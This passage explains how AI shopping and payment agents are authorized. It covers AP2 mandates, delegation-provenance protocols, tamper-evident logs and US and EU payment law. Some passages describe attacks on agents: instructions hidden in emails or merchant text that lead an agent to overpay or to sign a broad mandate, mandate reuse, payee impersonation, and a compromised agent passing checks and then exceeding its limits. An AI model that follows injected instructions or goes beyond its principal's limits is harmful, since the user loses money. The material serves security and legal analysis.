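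A shared record would also help with events after the purchase, which EMVCo mentions as one reason to share this information. If Ana returned the $85 item, her remaining budget should presumably rise to $140, but AP2's rule only describes adding to the total.

Whoever ran the record could learn a lot about Ana's shopping, which selective disclosure is meant to prevent, and an outage could stop her agent from buying anything. EMVCo didn't say in its announcement who would operate the services. The proposal covers only card payments, so a bank transfer might not count toward the total. Public comments on the draft closed on September 30.

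### What security researchers have found

The earliest of three recent studies, *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), simulated attacks on AP2's first version that use an approval twice or in the wrong place. All four researchers work at eBay. An agent that isn't malicious can also cause this problem, because software often retries a request when it gets no answer.

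Their verifier adds two checks. To stop someone from using a mandate with the wrong merchant, it computes a hash of the circumstances:

context hash = *H*(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ permitted action)

and compares it with a hash inside the signed mandate. To stop a second use, it records a one-time number from each mandate and rejects any number it has already seen. When the researchers tested the checks separately, each one stopped attacks that the other missed. Together they stopped 100% of the attacks and rejected no legitimate requests, with an average delay of about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second.

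A baseline verifier stopped none of the attacks, but the researchers wrote it themselves and had it check only the signature and expiry date, so it could hardly have caught a copy of a valid mandate. The more useful finding is that the missing checks add little overhead. Version 0.2 ties each closed mandate to an invoice and each open one to the agent's key, which should prevent many attempts to redirect a payment. Keeping a record of used mandates is still optional for the bank.

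Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight of them high. They couldn't find a complete public deployment to test, so they built their own. In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera for no more than $50. According to the merchant's catalog, the purchase may need authorization for up to $80, and the payee will be determined at checkout. A recent change to the agent's instructions lets it accept such explanations, so it writes an open mandate with an $80 maximum and no limit on the payee. The scenario assumes that the user believes the explanation and approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the $50 camera, and every signature is valid.

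The researchers rated reuse of a mandate as only a medium threat, largely because they averaged a conventional severity score with a score for how much AI agents make the threat worse. Reuse scored 8.9 out of 10 for conventional severity, higher than the 8.3 for planting misleading text in front of the agent, which they rated a high threat. A bank that cares more about losses than about what is new with AI should put reuse near the top of its list.

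Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, wrote mathematical models of AP2 and three other protocols. They used the program Tamarin to look for sequences of messages that break a security rule. They found 40 previously undocumented problems, 10 of them in AP2, and confirmed for each that a small change to the model removed it.

One of the AP2 problems could let a fraudster pass as Ana's approved payee, the roofer. AP2's own verification code compares merchants' ID numbers only if both records contain one. Otherwise it compares names and websites, which a fraudster could copy into their own record. AP2's definition of a merchant requires an ID, but its published example of a payee list leaves the ID out, so a developer who copies the example may end up with the weaker check.

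If the developer leaves out one optional value, the code also verifies a payment mandate without confirming that it belongs to the final invoice. When the researchers supplied that value, the same code rejected a mismatched invoice. They tested AP2's published code rather than live payment systems, where other companies in the chain may run further checks.

The specification is inconsistent in places. Amount ranges take whole cents, but AP2's example range shows "100.50", and its example budget appears to be in dollars. If a verifier read Ana's 500000 as dollars, her ceiling would rise from $5,000 to $500,000. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* points out a conflict over which signature algorithms merchants may use. One page of the AP2 documentation requires a signature type that includes a random number, while another also accepts other types if the merchant adds randomness to the invoice. The randomness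 prevents someone who has only the invoice's hash from guessing what Ana bought.

### What remains unsettled

Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that coordinates a user's authorization and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it. As of August 2026, AP2's documentation still described standardization as future work for two FIDO groups, one on authentication for agents and one on payments. A bank that adopts either format now will probably see it change.

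Neither specification has rules for resolving disputes. AP2 lists the checks a dispute examiner must run on the mandates and receipts, but it doesn't cover who decides the case, how long each party must keep its records, or how to get them from a party that refuses. If Ana's bank had only the payment mandate, it would know the amount and payee but might need the roofer's copy of the checkout mandate to learn what the $4,800 was for. AP2 suggests an automatic way to request that copy would be useful but leaves it to a future version.

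AP2 also doesn't cover transferring a mandate from one agent to another. If Ana's agent hired a specialist agent to deal with roofers, the specialist couldn't sign under her mandate, because the mandate names the first agent's key. Sharing the private key would get around this, but then the bank couldn't tell which agent had paid.

Cancellation is another weak point. AP2 recommends that the shopping agent let users manage their active mandates, but it treats management through a separate wallet as out of scope. If Ana changed her mind on Wednesday night, she might have to ask the agent to stop using the mandate. The bank's required steps don't clearly include checking whether she has withdrawn it, so an agent that didn't act on her request could still present a valid mandate until Friday. Until the specifications cover this, Ana should also tell the bank directly, and the bank should record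 the time of her message.

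## Keeping the record through chains of agents and over time

Suppose Ana's agent agrees on a price with the roofer, then hands the job to a payment agent that another company runs. The payment agent calls a payment tool, which sends the money. Ana's agent had her full instruction, "Pay the roofer's deposit, no more than $5,000, by Friday". The payment agent gets only the message "Pay Hill Street Roofing $4,800", and the tool gets only an amount and an account number. The tool's operator can later identify the payment agent, but has no record of Ana.

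This is common, according to *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026). Popular software for running several agents passes tasks along as plain-language descriptions, with no cryptographic link to the person who approved the work. The payment agent therefore can't tell a request that began with Ana from one that an attacker planted in a web page. OAuth token exchange can name Ana and her agents in a token, but an authorization server must issue it. An earlier paper on the same design, *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), cites a survey of 30 deployed agent systems in which only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

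### Each handover may only narrow the authority

Ana's agent can't give away authority that Ana never gave it. Suppose she let it read her email, request quotes and pay Hill Street Roofing. It may pass on the permission to pay that roofer, but not permission to pay anyone else:

payment agent's permissions ⊆ Ana's agent's permissions ⊆ what Ana approved

Her prohibitions must also apply to every agent in the chain, and the payment agent's deadline can't be later than the one she set. The rule limits the damage a bad agent can do, but it doesn't stop the payment agent from misusing a permission it properly holds, for example by paying before the roofer has sent a contract.

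Nelson proposes an unusually strict version in the Delegation Receipt Protocol. An agent must pass on fewer permitted actions than it has, and the recommended limit is three levels of handover before somebody has to go back to the user. Oddly, if Ana had allowed her agent only to pay Hill Street Roofing, it couldn't hand that job to a payment agent, because both would have the same list of permitted actions. Giving the payment agent a shorter deadline wouldn't help, since the comparison covers only actions.

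### Human Delegation Provenance: a signed entry at each handover

Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) attaches a record to the task and adds an entry whenever an agent handles it. An issuer starts the record on Ana's behalf. She could be the issuer herself, but it would more likely be the company that runs her agent. The issuer writes down an identifier for Ana, a description of what she authorized, a session number and an expiry time, and signs them. Each later entry names an agent, gives the time and summarizes what the agent intends to do. For two handovers, the signatures are roughly:

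*s*₀ = Sign(issuer's key, Ana's authorization)

*s*₁ = Sign(issuer's key, *s*₀ ‖ entry 1)

*s*₂ = Sign(issuer's key, *s*₀ ‖ entry 1 ‖ *s*₁ ‖ entry 2)

Because *s*₂ covers everything before it, nobody without the issuer's key can rewrite entry 1 and leave entry 2 valid.

The same key appears in all three lines. In the current version, the issuer alone signs every entry, so a signature shows that the issuer recorded a handover, but not that the payment agent took part in it. Dalugoda plans to let each agent sign for itself in a later version.

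A bank that receives the record runs seven checks. It confirms the version, the expiry time, the issuer's signature on the authorization, the numbering of the entries, the signature on each entry, the limit on the number of handovers (if there is one) and the session number. It can do this offline with the issuer's public key. None of the checks compares the payment with what Ana authorized, so the record would still pass if the payment agent sent $48,000. The description of her task is free text, and Dalugoda leaves its enforcement to other software.

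The record can also be incomplete. If someone deletes the last entry, the remaining entries still pass verification, because each signature covers only what came before it. An agent can also act without adding an entry. The bank could catch a missing entry if it knew how many to expect from another source, such as a receipt.

### The Delegation Receipt Protocol: Ana signs first

Under Nelson's protocol, the operator shows Ana the instructions it will give the agent before the agent starts. Ana then uses her key to sign a hash of those instructions, along with the actions she permits, her prohibitions and her time limits. The agent may not act until a log has confirmed the signed record, which Nelson calls a delegation receipt.

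The hash is meant to catch an operator that changes the instructions after the user approves them. Suppose Ana approved "compare three roofers and pay the cheapest", and the operator later changed this to "prefer roofers who pay us a commission". The new text would have a different hash, so the check before the payment would fail. Nelson says the public log alone can prove such a change. That seems too strong, because the log contains the hash of the instructions Ana approved, and proving a change also requires trustworthy evidence of the instructions the agent received.

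The protocol lists up to 15 checks for each action. They cover cancellation, Ana's signature, the time, the permitted actions, her prohibitions and the operator's instructions. They can also cover whether the operator has swapped the AI model. The software must log refusals as well as approvals, so an investigator could see that the payment agent tried four other accounts before it paid the roofer.

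Ana may not know what permissions her agent needs. The protocol can first run the agent in a simulation with invented data, list what the agent tries to do, and turn the list into a plain-language summary for her to edit and sign. This seems more useful than asking her to guess. The protocol also has a "guided mode", which runs the simulation, approves the resulting list and produces the receipt automatically. If an operator used this mode, Ana may never have read the list, so the bank should ask whether it was used.

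Two details would cause trouble in Ana's case. The standard format for a permission has an action and a resource but no amount, so her $5,000 limit would have to go into an extension or the operator's instructions. Under the handover rules, Ana's agent is supposed to sign the link between the original receipt and the narrower one it creates for the payment agent. But the written procedure checks this signature only if there is one, and it uses the public key in the original receipt, which is Ana's, not her agent's. Read literally, the procedure might accept a narrower receipt from a stranger. A bank should insist on a signature from a key that it can trace to Ana's agent.

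### The Authority Protocol: check again before paying

A signed grant shows what Ana allowed when she signed it, and she may have changed her mind since. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, therefore keep the record of a grant separate from the decision about whether it still applies. Their Authority Protocol is a design from the company ChainIT, where all five are executives. It is aimed mainly at businesses, but an adapted version for Ana would work roughly like this:

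1. The agent proposes a payment. It has no access to the account itself.
2. The system computes a hash of the exact transaction, including the payer, payee, account, amount and expiry time.
3. It checks the agent's current authority, the evidence about the payee and whether anyone has cancelled the grant.
4. It reserves the amount against the remaining limit.
5. If the payment exceeds what the agent may do alone, for example because the payee is new, a person with authority approves that exact hash. The system then repeats its checks.
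6. It issues a credential that works once, for this transaction, and expires within seconds or minutes.
7. The software that connects to the bank recomputes the hash from the real payment instruction, uses up the credential and sends the payment.

The reservation in step 4 keeps agents that spend at the same moment from exceeding a shared limit. In the paper's example, $5,000 remains of a monthly limit when two requests for $4,000 each arrive together. If the system checked both against the same balance, it would approve $8,000. Instead, it reserves $4,000 for one request, which leaves $1,000, and refuses the other. For this to work across two payment companies, they would have to share one reservation system.

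The grant also specifies whether the agent may delegate further. In the paper's example it may not, so Ana's agent couldn't have used a separate payment agent without a broader grant.

| Design | Who signs | If the payment agent tries to send $48,000 | Whom the bank still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Delegation Provenance | The issuer signs the authorization and every entry | The record still verifies | The issuer, and the agents to report what they do |
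| Delegation Receipt Protocol | Ana signs the limits, and agents sign log entries for their actions | The payment fails only if someone has added a check on the amount | The operator's screen and software, the log and the time-stamping service |
| Authority Protocol | ChainIT signs the credentials, and the agent proves that it holds a linked key | The payment exceeds the limit and needs a person's approval | ChainIT, its data sources and the software that sends the payment |

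There is little evidence about how well any of these designs works. HDP's code is public, and Dalugoda reports that checking a record with ten handovers takes less than two milliseconds, but describes no experiment behind that figure. Nelson's company reports that an early prototype passed 1,305 tests. Those tests show that the code does what its developers expected, but not that it would survive an attack. The prototype only imitates the secure hardware that would detect a swapped model, and Nelson acknowledges that without further protection a compromised agent could pass the checks and then ignore its limits. Blackburn and colleagues report no test results, but they list what their design can't prevent, including deception, coercion and a break-in at ChainIT.

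HDP and the Delegation Receipt Protocol are Internet-Drafts (individual proposals to the IETF), not standards. The June version of Nelson's draft expires on December 15, 2026.

### What an append-only log can show

In an append-only log, people can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. Many such logs use a hash tree. Suppose a log has four entries:

1. Ana's signed limits
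2. The handover to the payment agent
3. The $4,800 payment
4. The roofer's receipt

The log computes a hash of each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs:

*h*₁ = *H*(entry 1), and likewise *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄

*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂)

*h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)

root = *H*(*h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄)

Suppose the bank saves the root on Thursday. If someone later changes the limit in entry 1 to $50,000, *h*₁ changes, which changes *h*₁₂ and then the root, so the altered log's root no longer matches the one the bank saved.

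The bank can also confirm that the payment is in the log without seeing the other entries. It computes *h*₃ from the payment record, gets *h*₄ and *h*₁₂ from the log, and uses all three to compute the root. For a log with a million entries, it would need about 20 hashes.

All of this depends on someone other than the log's operator having kept a copy of the root. Otherwise the operator could change entry 1 and recompute the whole tree. The operator could also cut off the latest entries, or show one version to Ana and another to the bank. Nelson recommends sending the root to an independently monitored log, which would help people who hold different versions discover the mismatch.

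A log can't show an event that nobody entered. If the payment agent made a second payment and didn't log it, the four entries would produce the same root. To find it, the bank would have to compare the log with its own account records, which include every payment that left the account.

The log also cannot make a false entry true. If Ana's son signed the limits with her phone, the log would preserve his instruction under her name. It could prove that nobody altered the instruction afterwards, which might make the false record more convincing.

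### When Ana cancels a payment in progress

To cancel a delegation receipt, Ana signs a cancellation and adds it to the log, and her permission ends at the time the log records. But the payment agent may not find out at once. Suppose this happens on Thursday:

- 10:14:00: The payment agent downloads the latest cancellations and finds none from Ana.
- 10:14:20: The log records Ana's cancellation.
- 10:14:30: The payment agent sends the $4,800 payment to the bank.
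- 10:15:00: The payment agent downloads the list again and sees the cancellation.

The payment had no valid permission when the agent sent it, although the agent's information was only 30 seconds old. Nelson recommends updates every 60 seconds for agents that act in real time, but software may rely on a saved list for up to an hour by default.

If Ana had cancelled at 10:14:40 instead, the payment would already have been on its way. Nelson's draft requires the software to abort such an action immediately, which is possible only if the bank can still stop the transfer. Once the money has gone, cancelling the permission doesn't bring it back, so Ana would need a refund or a recall. The bank should therefore record when it received the payment request, when it learned of the cancellation and when it could no longer stop the transfer.

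If the connection drops after the agent sends a payment request, the bank may or may not have received it. Blackburn and colleagues require the software to treat the payment's status as unknown and look it up by its reference number before trying again. Otherwise, the agent could pay the roofer twice, or tell Ana it had cancelled a payment that he had already received.

The Authority Protocol would shorten the gap by checking for cancellations again just before payment. It lets low-risk payments rely on a saved status as long as

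current time − time of saved status ≤ permitted age

With a limit of ten minutes (an invented figure), it could miss a cancellation for that long. A new payee requires a live check, so Ana's first payment to the roofer would get one. HDP cannot cancel one agent's permission in the middle of a chain. The record remains valid until the session ends or the record expires, by default after 24 hours.

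When agents work in a chain, it is easy to cancel too little. In Nelson's protocol, an option in the cancellation request determines whether cancelling the receipt of Ana's agent also cancels the payment agent's receipt. This lets a company remove one agent without stopping the rest, but a consumer who taps "Cancel" almost certainly wants everything to stop.

If Ana loses her phone, she may also be unable to cancel a receipt herself. The draft requires her to sign the cancellation with the same key that signed the receipt, and that key may have been on the phone. The operator can cancel receipts issued under its instructions, so Ana should be able to reach the operator without her phone.

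### Who says what time it was

Whether Ana cancelled before the payment may depend on whose clock the bank believes. A time-stamping authority is an outside service that signs a hash together with the time:

time-stamp = Sign(authority's key, *H*(record) ‖ time)

The authority doesn't need to see the record. Its signature shows that the record existed by that time, but not when Ana made it, since she could have signed it days earlier.

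Nelson's protocol requires such a timestamp for every receipt and cancellation. It also recommends allowing up to five minutes for differences between clocks, so a payment made at 5:03 p.m. might be accepted despite a 5 p.m. deadline. No outside authority confirms the times in HDP, so an issuer could backdate an entry.

### How long to keep the record, and what to delete

A dispute can begin long after a permission expires. Dalugoda recommends basing the storage period on the record's expiry time, but a bank that deleted records soon after they expired might have nothing left by the time Ana received her statement. The bank would do better to count from the last date on which she or the roofer could bring a claim. Besides the signed text, it should keep the public keys, the evidence that linked Ana's key to her, the time-stamps, the relevant hashes from the log, any AP2 receipts and a copy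 of the approval screen. If a notary recorded a session with her, the bank should find out when the notary may delete the recording.

Keeping these records conflicts with privacy. A chain of agents may pass Ana's name and plans to several companies that only need to know that somebody approved the work. HDP lets an issuer replace her name with a meaningless identifier and keep the list that matches identifiers to names elsewhere. If Ana asks the issuer to delete her data, it can delete her entry in the list and leave the chain intact, but the chain would then no longer prove that Ana approved anything. European law allows organizations to refuse deletion when they need the data for legal claims, so an issuer shouldn't delete the entry during a dispute.

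Simply removing her name from an HDP record doesn't work as well, because the issuer's signature covers it and would no longer verify.

An append-only log makes deletion harder still. The Authority Protocol keeps its evidence permanently and records every change as a new entry. It is safer to log only a hash and keep the document in ordinary storage, where the bank can delete it. The hash should include a random salt, as in AP2's selective disclosure, and the bank should delete the salt along with the document. Hashes can still reveal patterns. Each entry in Nelson's log includes a hash of the submitter's public key, so if Ana submitted her own receipts with one key, an observer could count how often she delegated something.

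### Signatures that have to last for decades

Suppose that in 2026 Ana signs an authorization for her agent to sell her house, and her heirs dispute it in 2050. By then, someone might be able to work out her private key from her public key. A forger could then create an authorization, date it 2026 and sign it as Ana, and checking the signatures would not distinguish it from the real one.

The remedy is to renew the evidence while the old signature is still secure. In 2035, say, an archive could ask a time-stamping authority with a stronger algorithm to sign everything collected so far:

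renewal = Sign(new key, *H*ₙₑw(document ‖ Ana's signature ‖ old time-stamp) ‖ 2035)

A court in 2050 would then know that Ana's signature existed in 2035, when nobody could have forged it. Ana doesn't have to sign again, so this works even after her death. The archive has to include the document itself, not just its old hash, because the hash function could fail too. It also has to repeat the process before the newer algorithm weakens, because a renewal made after the old signature becomes forgeable proves very little.

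HDP and Nelson's protocol both use signatures that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Nelson expects upgraded phones and security keys to solve this without a redesign, but an upgrade wouldn't protect receipts Ana had already signed.

The schedule for replacing such signatures is getting shorter. In their December 2026 joint statement on cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum algorithms in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than planned. That week, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster and make their algorithms easy to replace (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

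The ability to replace algorithms matters because new ones can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack didn't affect any systems in use. For a house sale, an archive could add two time-stamps based on unrelated mathematics, so that one would remain valid if the other failed. The record of a roofer's deposit doesn't need these precautions, because the deadline for disputing the deposit should pass long before the signature becomes forgeable.

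## What the law accepts as authorization

A court hearing Ana's dispute might have a signed mandate, a log and a copy of the approval screen, but it would have to assess them under rules written mostly for people who act for other people. Contract and agency law determine whether Ana owes the roofer a deposit, while payment law determines whether her bank must refund the $4,800, so she could succeed on one question and fail on the other.

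### Authority when the agent is software

Agency law applies when one person acts for another. American courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars. To see how its rules work, suppose Ana had asked her neighbor Ben to pay the roofer.

Ben has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what Ana has said or done, that she wants him to make the payment. Her instruction lets him pay $4,800. But if she had often told him that she never pays builders without a written contract, he probably couldn't reasonably believe she wanted him to pay without one, even though her instruction didn't mention a contract.

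Apparent authority protects the roofer. Suppose Ana tells him, "Ben is handling this for me", and privately tells Ben not to go above $5,000. If Ben agrees to a $5,200 deposit, the agreement may bind Ana, because her own words gave the roofer good reason to think Ben could make it. Ben's claim that he has authority isn't enough by itself, because Ana must have said or done something to suggest it.

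Ana can also ratify the agreement, which means approving it afterwards. She might do this by telling the roofer to start work once she knows about the $5,200 price. To ratify the agreement, she has to know the important facts, and she can't keep the repair but reject the price.

These rules fit an AI agent badly because the Restatement requires an agent to be a person. A comment classifies computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them, even when they malfunction unexpectedly. On that view, Ana used a tool to pay the roofer herself. This can be harsher on her than agency law, under which a promise that Ben had no authority to make might not bind her. She can't make the same argument about a tool, because a tool has no authority to exceed.

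Tribunals have been unwilling to let a company blame its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about discounted bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

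The law is less clear when the software makes a bad bargain. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The judges asked what the winning side's programmer knew when he wrote his program. He hadn't known that anyone would trade by mistake, so the mistake did not undo the contracts. That test suits a program that always responds the same way to the same input, but it is less useful for a language model, whose programmers can't predict what it will agree to.

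Signed mandates make apparent authority easier to judge, since they record what the principal told the other side. If the roofer has seen a $5,000 ceiling, he can't reasonably believe that the agent may agree to $5,200. But the Agent Payments Protocol normally hides the ceiling from him, and a private limit generally doesn't protect a principal from someone who had no reason to know of it. Hiding the ceiling helps Ana bargain, but it could leave her owing more than her limit, even if her bank correctly refuses to pay.

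### The power of attorney

The closest human precedent for a standing permission is the power of attorney, a document in which a principal authorizes someone to act for her. More than half of U.S. states have adopted the Uniform Law Commission's model text, the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), often with changes.

Under the model text, Ana's signature is enough to create the power. She doesn't need a notary, but an acknowledgment creates a presumption that her signature is genuine. It also protects a bank that accepts the document in good faith, as long as the bank doesn't actually know of a problem. The bank may treat the power as valid, still in force and properly used, even if Ana had cancelled it or her human agent was going beyond it. The protection extends to forged documents that appear to have a proper acknowledgment. Good faith here means honesty, so a bank that honestly missed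 a warning sign is generally protected.

Under one version of the act's rules on refusal, the bank has seven business days to accept an acknowledged power or ask for more information. It may ask the human agent to certify facts under penalty of perjury, or ask for a lawyer's opinion, and it then has five more business days. It can't insist on its own form. It may refuse if it knows that Ana ended the power, if it believes in good faith that the human agent lacks authority, or if it knows that somebody has reported that agent to the authorities for suspected abuse. A bank that refuses without a permitted reason may face a court order and have to pay the other side's legal costs.

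Banks had often refused valid powers of attorney, which made the documents useless to people who had become too ill to sign anything else. To persuade banks to accept them, the drafters moved much of the risk to the principal, who had at least chosen the person she trusted.

Ana can't appoint software under the act, because the act requires an agent to be a person. A company counts as a person, so she could appoint the company that runs her AI agent. The company would then have to act in good faith, follow her reasonable expectations where it knew them, and keep records of what it spent. Most providers would probably decline the appointment. If she acknowledged a page that named the software's key, the page would be evidence of what she wanted, but the act would neither require the bank to accept it nor protect the bank if it did.

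People have also abused powers of attorney. In 2009, a New York jury convicted Anthony Marshall of stealing from his mother, the philanthropist Brooke Astor. He held her power of attorney, and the most serious charge concerned a raise of about $1 million he gave himself for managing her money. The document was no defense, because authority to manage her money didn't include taking it for himself.

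When a power of attorney is invalid, it is hard to assign the loss fairly because both the person who supposedly signed it and the party that relied on it may be innocent. In *Vine v. State Employees' Retirement Board* (2010), a Pennsylvania woman said that her husband had her mark a power of attorney with an X while she was incapacitated after a car accident. He used it to change her retirement benefits. The state's highest court held that a law protecting people who rely on such documents didn't apply if the document was void from the start. Pennsylvania's legislature later strengthened the protection.

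Nobody has reliable national figures for this kind of abuse. Much of it happens within families, and many victims are too ill to complain. The uniform act is meant to limit it by requiring explicit words before a human agent can make gifts, change who inherits an account or hand the authority to someone else. The same requirement would suit AI agents, so that a general permission to "handle my finances" shouldn't be enough for an agent to give Ana's money away or hire another agent.

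### Electronic signatures and contracts made by software

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is in force in every state except New York, which has its own statute. Under section 9, an electronic signature is Ana's if it was her act. Anyone may prove this "in any manner", including by showing how well a security procedure works. Her bank or the roofer could therefore offer the passkey's design as evidence. A valid signature doesn't settle the matter, though, because it wouldn't be her act if her son had unlocked the phone and signed without her permission.

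According to the official comments, a person's acts include those of an electronic agent, a program that works without anyone reviewing each step. The comments describe such a program as the person's tool. The drafters expected programs that follow preset rules, but foresaw software that could act autonomously and left courts free to adapt.

Section 14 confirms that two programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it or read the terms. If Ana's agent accepts a quote from the roofer's booking system at 3 a.m., a contract can form even if she and the roofer are both asleep. Other law determines the terms and whether the agent's acceptance counts as Ana's.

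Section 10 lets an individual undo some errors made while dealing with somebody else's program. Suppose Ana herself types $48,000 instead of $4,800 into the roofer's automated payment page, and the page gives her no chance to correct it. She can undo the mistake if she promptly tells the roofer, follows his reasonable instructions for returning anything she received, and hasn't benefited from it. A confirmation screen would remove this right, whether or not she read it. The right covers only errors by an "individual", so if her own agent made the same error, she would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which usually gives less help.

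The same section covers changes in transmission. If Ana and the roofer had agreed to check signatures and he skipped a check that would have revealed an altered amount, she could avoid the effect of the alteration. Parties who want this protection should agree on the check before the agent starts work.

The federal *ESIGN Act* (2000) similarly bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract merely because an electronic agent was involved in making it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The act doesn't provide a test for attribution, so other law has to supply one.

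The *UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), from a United Nations trade law body, gives a fuller answer. If the parties have agreed how to attribute a system's actions, their agreement applies. Otherwise, the model law attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The roofer couldn't rely on an action by Ana's agent if she couldn't reasonably have expected it and he knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. He couldn't hold her to a $48,000 deposit for a $12,000 roof, but he could probably hold her to $5,200, because he would have had no reason to suspect that she didn't expect that price. This seems a sensible way to divide the risk, but the model law isn't binding until a legislature enacts it.

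### When a payment is "unauthorized"

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* largely leaves bank payments to other statutes. In the United States, Regulation E applies to most electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. *Mitigating Risks for Banks, Fintech Companies and Payment Processors* summarizes the regulation's definition of an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority. The consumer must also have received no benefit from the transfer, so Ana's claim would be weaker if the roofer had credited the $4,800 to work she wanted.

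The bank initially has the burden of proving that a disputed transfer was authorized, and it can't reject her claim without a reasonable investigation, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*. If the transfer was unauthorized, her share of the loss depends on how it happened and how soon she reported it. Benton (2025) reviews these rules in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. If her phone or card was stolen and she reports the theft within two business days of discovering it, her share is usually at most $50. Carelessness, such as writing down a PIN, doesn't increase it.

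However, a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorized if Ana gave the person who made it the means to use her account. For example, under the official commentary, a consumer is fully liable when a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority she gave them, unless she had told the bank that transfers by that person were no longer authorized. Goodwin, a law firm that represents financial technology companies, applies the same approach to AI agents in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). If Ana connected her agent to her account and it paid $5,200 despite her $5,000 limit, her bank probably wouldn't have to refund her. If she cancelled the permission only in the agent's app, she might still be liable for later payments, because the exception requires notice to the bank.

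The rule was easier to justify when customers handed a card to someone they knew. Ana can judge whether her son is trustworthy but has little chance of predicting how a language model will interpret an email. Software also isn't a "person" under the regulation. A bank could argue that Ana made the payment herself with a tool, or that the company behind the agent made it with access she had provided, and she would probably lose under either theory.

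The law is less settled if a thief hides instructions in an email and the agent follows them. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a transfer is unauthorized when a thief makes it with login details he stole or obtained by deception. A thief who manipulates Ana's agent doesn't need her login details, but he has still started a transfer that she didn't authorize. Treating it as unauthorized seems the better reading, though her bank could reply that the request came from software she had given access to her account.

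Regulation Z governs credit cards. It treats a charge as authorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers charges by an agent that goes beyond its instructions. Cardholders can still dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. In practice, the merchant then bears the loss, and some customers who simply regret a purchase will claim there was a problem with delivery.

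Wire transfers and business payments mostly fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, state law that is less generous to customers. If a bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it. A business that gave its AI agent a signing key would find it hard to recover money wired with that key.

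None of these rules settles a dispute between a customer and the company that provides her agent. The law firm Goodwin expects courts to decide such cases on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. It gives the example of an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection, during which the passenger has to clear customs and check her bags again. The ticket meets every written condition, but she could argue that it also had to be usable, even though she hadn't said so. Goodwin recommends keeping a record of what the consumer reviewed and when, because a voice prompt or a ticked box isn't enough.

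Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer has consented to it in the agreed form. If Ana denied consenting, her bank would have to prove that it had authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and suffered no technical failure. Even then, a record that someone used her payment credentials would not "necessarily be sufficient" to prove that she authorized the payment. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. Ana might have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if she had committed fraud or been grossly negligent with her credentials.

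Giving a password to an unlicensed agent could look like gross negligence. Ana may fare better if a licensed payment initiation service provides the agent. Her bank would then refund her first, and the service would have to prove that its own part worked and compensate the bank if the service was at fault. This fills much of the gap that Goodwin describes between users and providers, but only when the provider is licensed.

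Regulators have said little about AI agents. Chargeflow (2026), a company that handles payment disputes for merchants, found no CFPB rule or guidance on them as of November 2026, and notes that Regulation E doesn't settle whether an agent can count as a person with authority. It also reports that on September 25 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said it was too early for new laws on AI agents and warned companies against using agents to avoid blame. He added that audit trails show what happened. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, also sees possible gaps in payment law but hasn't asked for immediate regulation.

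### The customer's permission and the platform's

Even if Ana can prove she authorized her agent, it may not be allowed to use a particular website. On November 4, 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser whose assistant can shop in a user's Amazon account. On March 9, 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of password-protected parts of Amazon's site, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", and concluded that this likely violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

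An earlier case supported the judge. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court held that a platform could withdraw a company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords.

The same court nevertheless lifted the order against Perplexity on August 4. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026), writing for the court, relied on how the Comet browser works. Comet runs on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Perplexity's computers never contact Amazon's. The user, not Perplexity, therefore "accesses" Amazon, and the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Smith was also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability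 for helping Perplexity.

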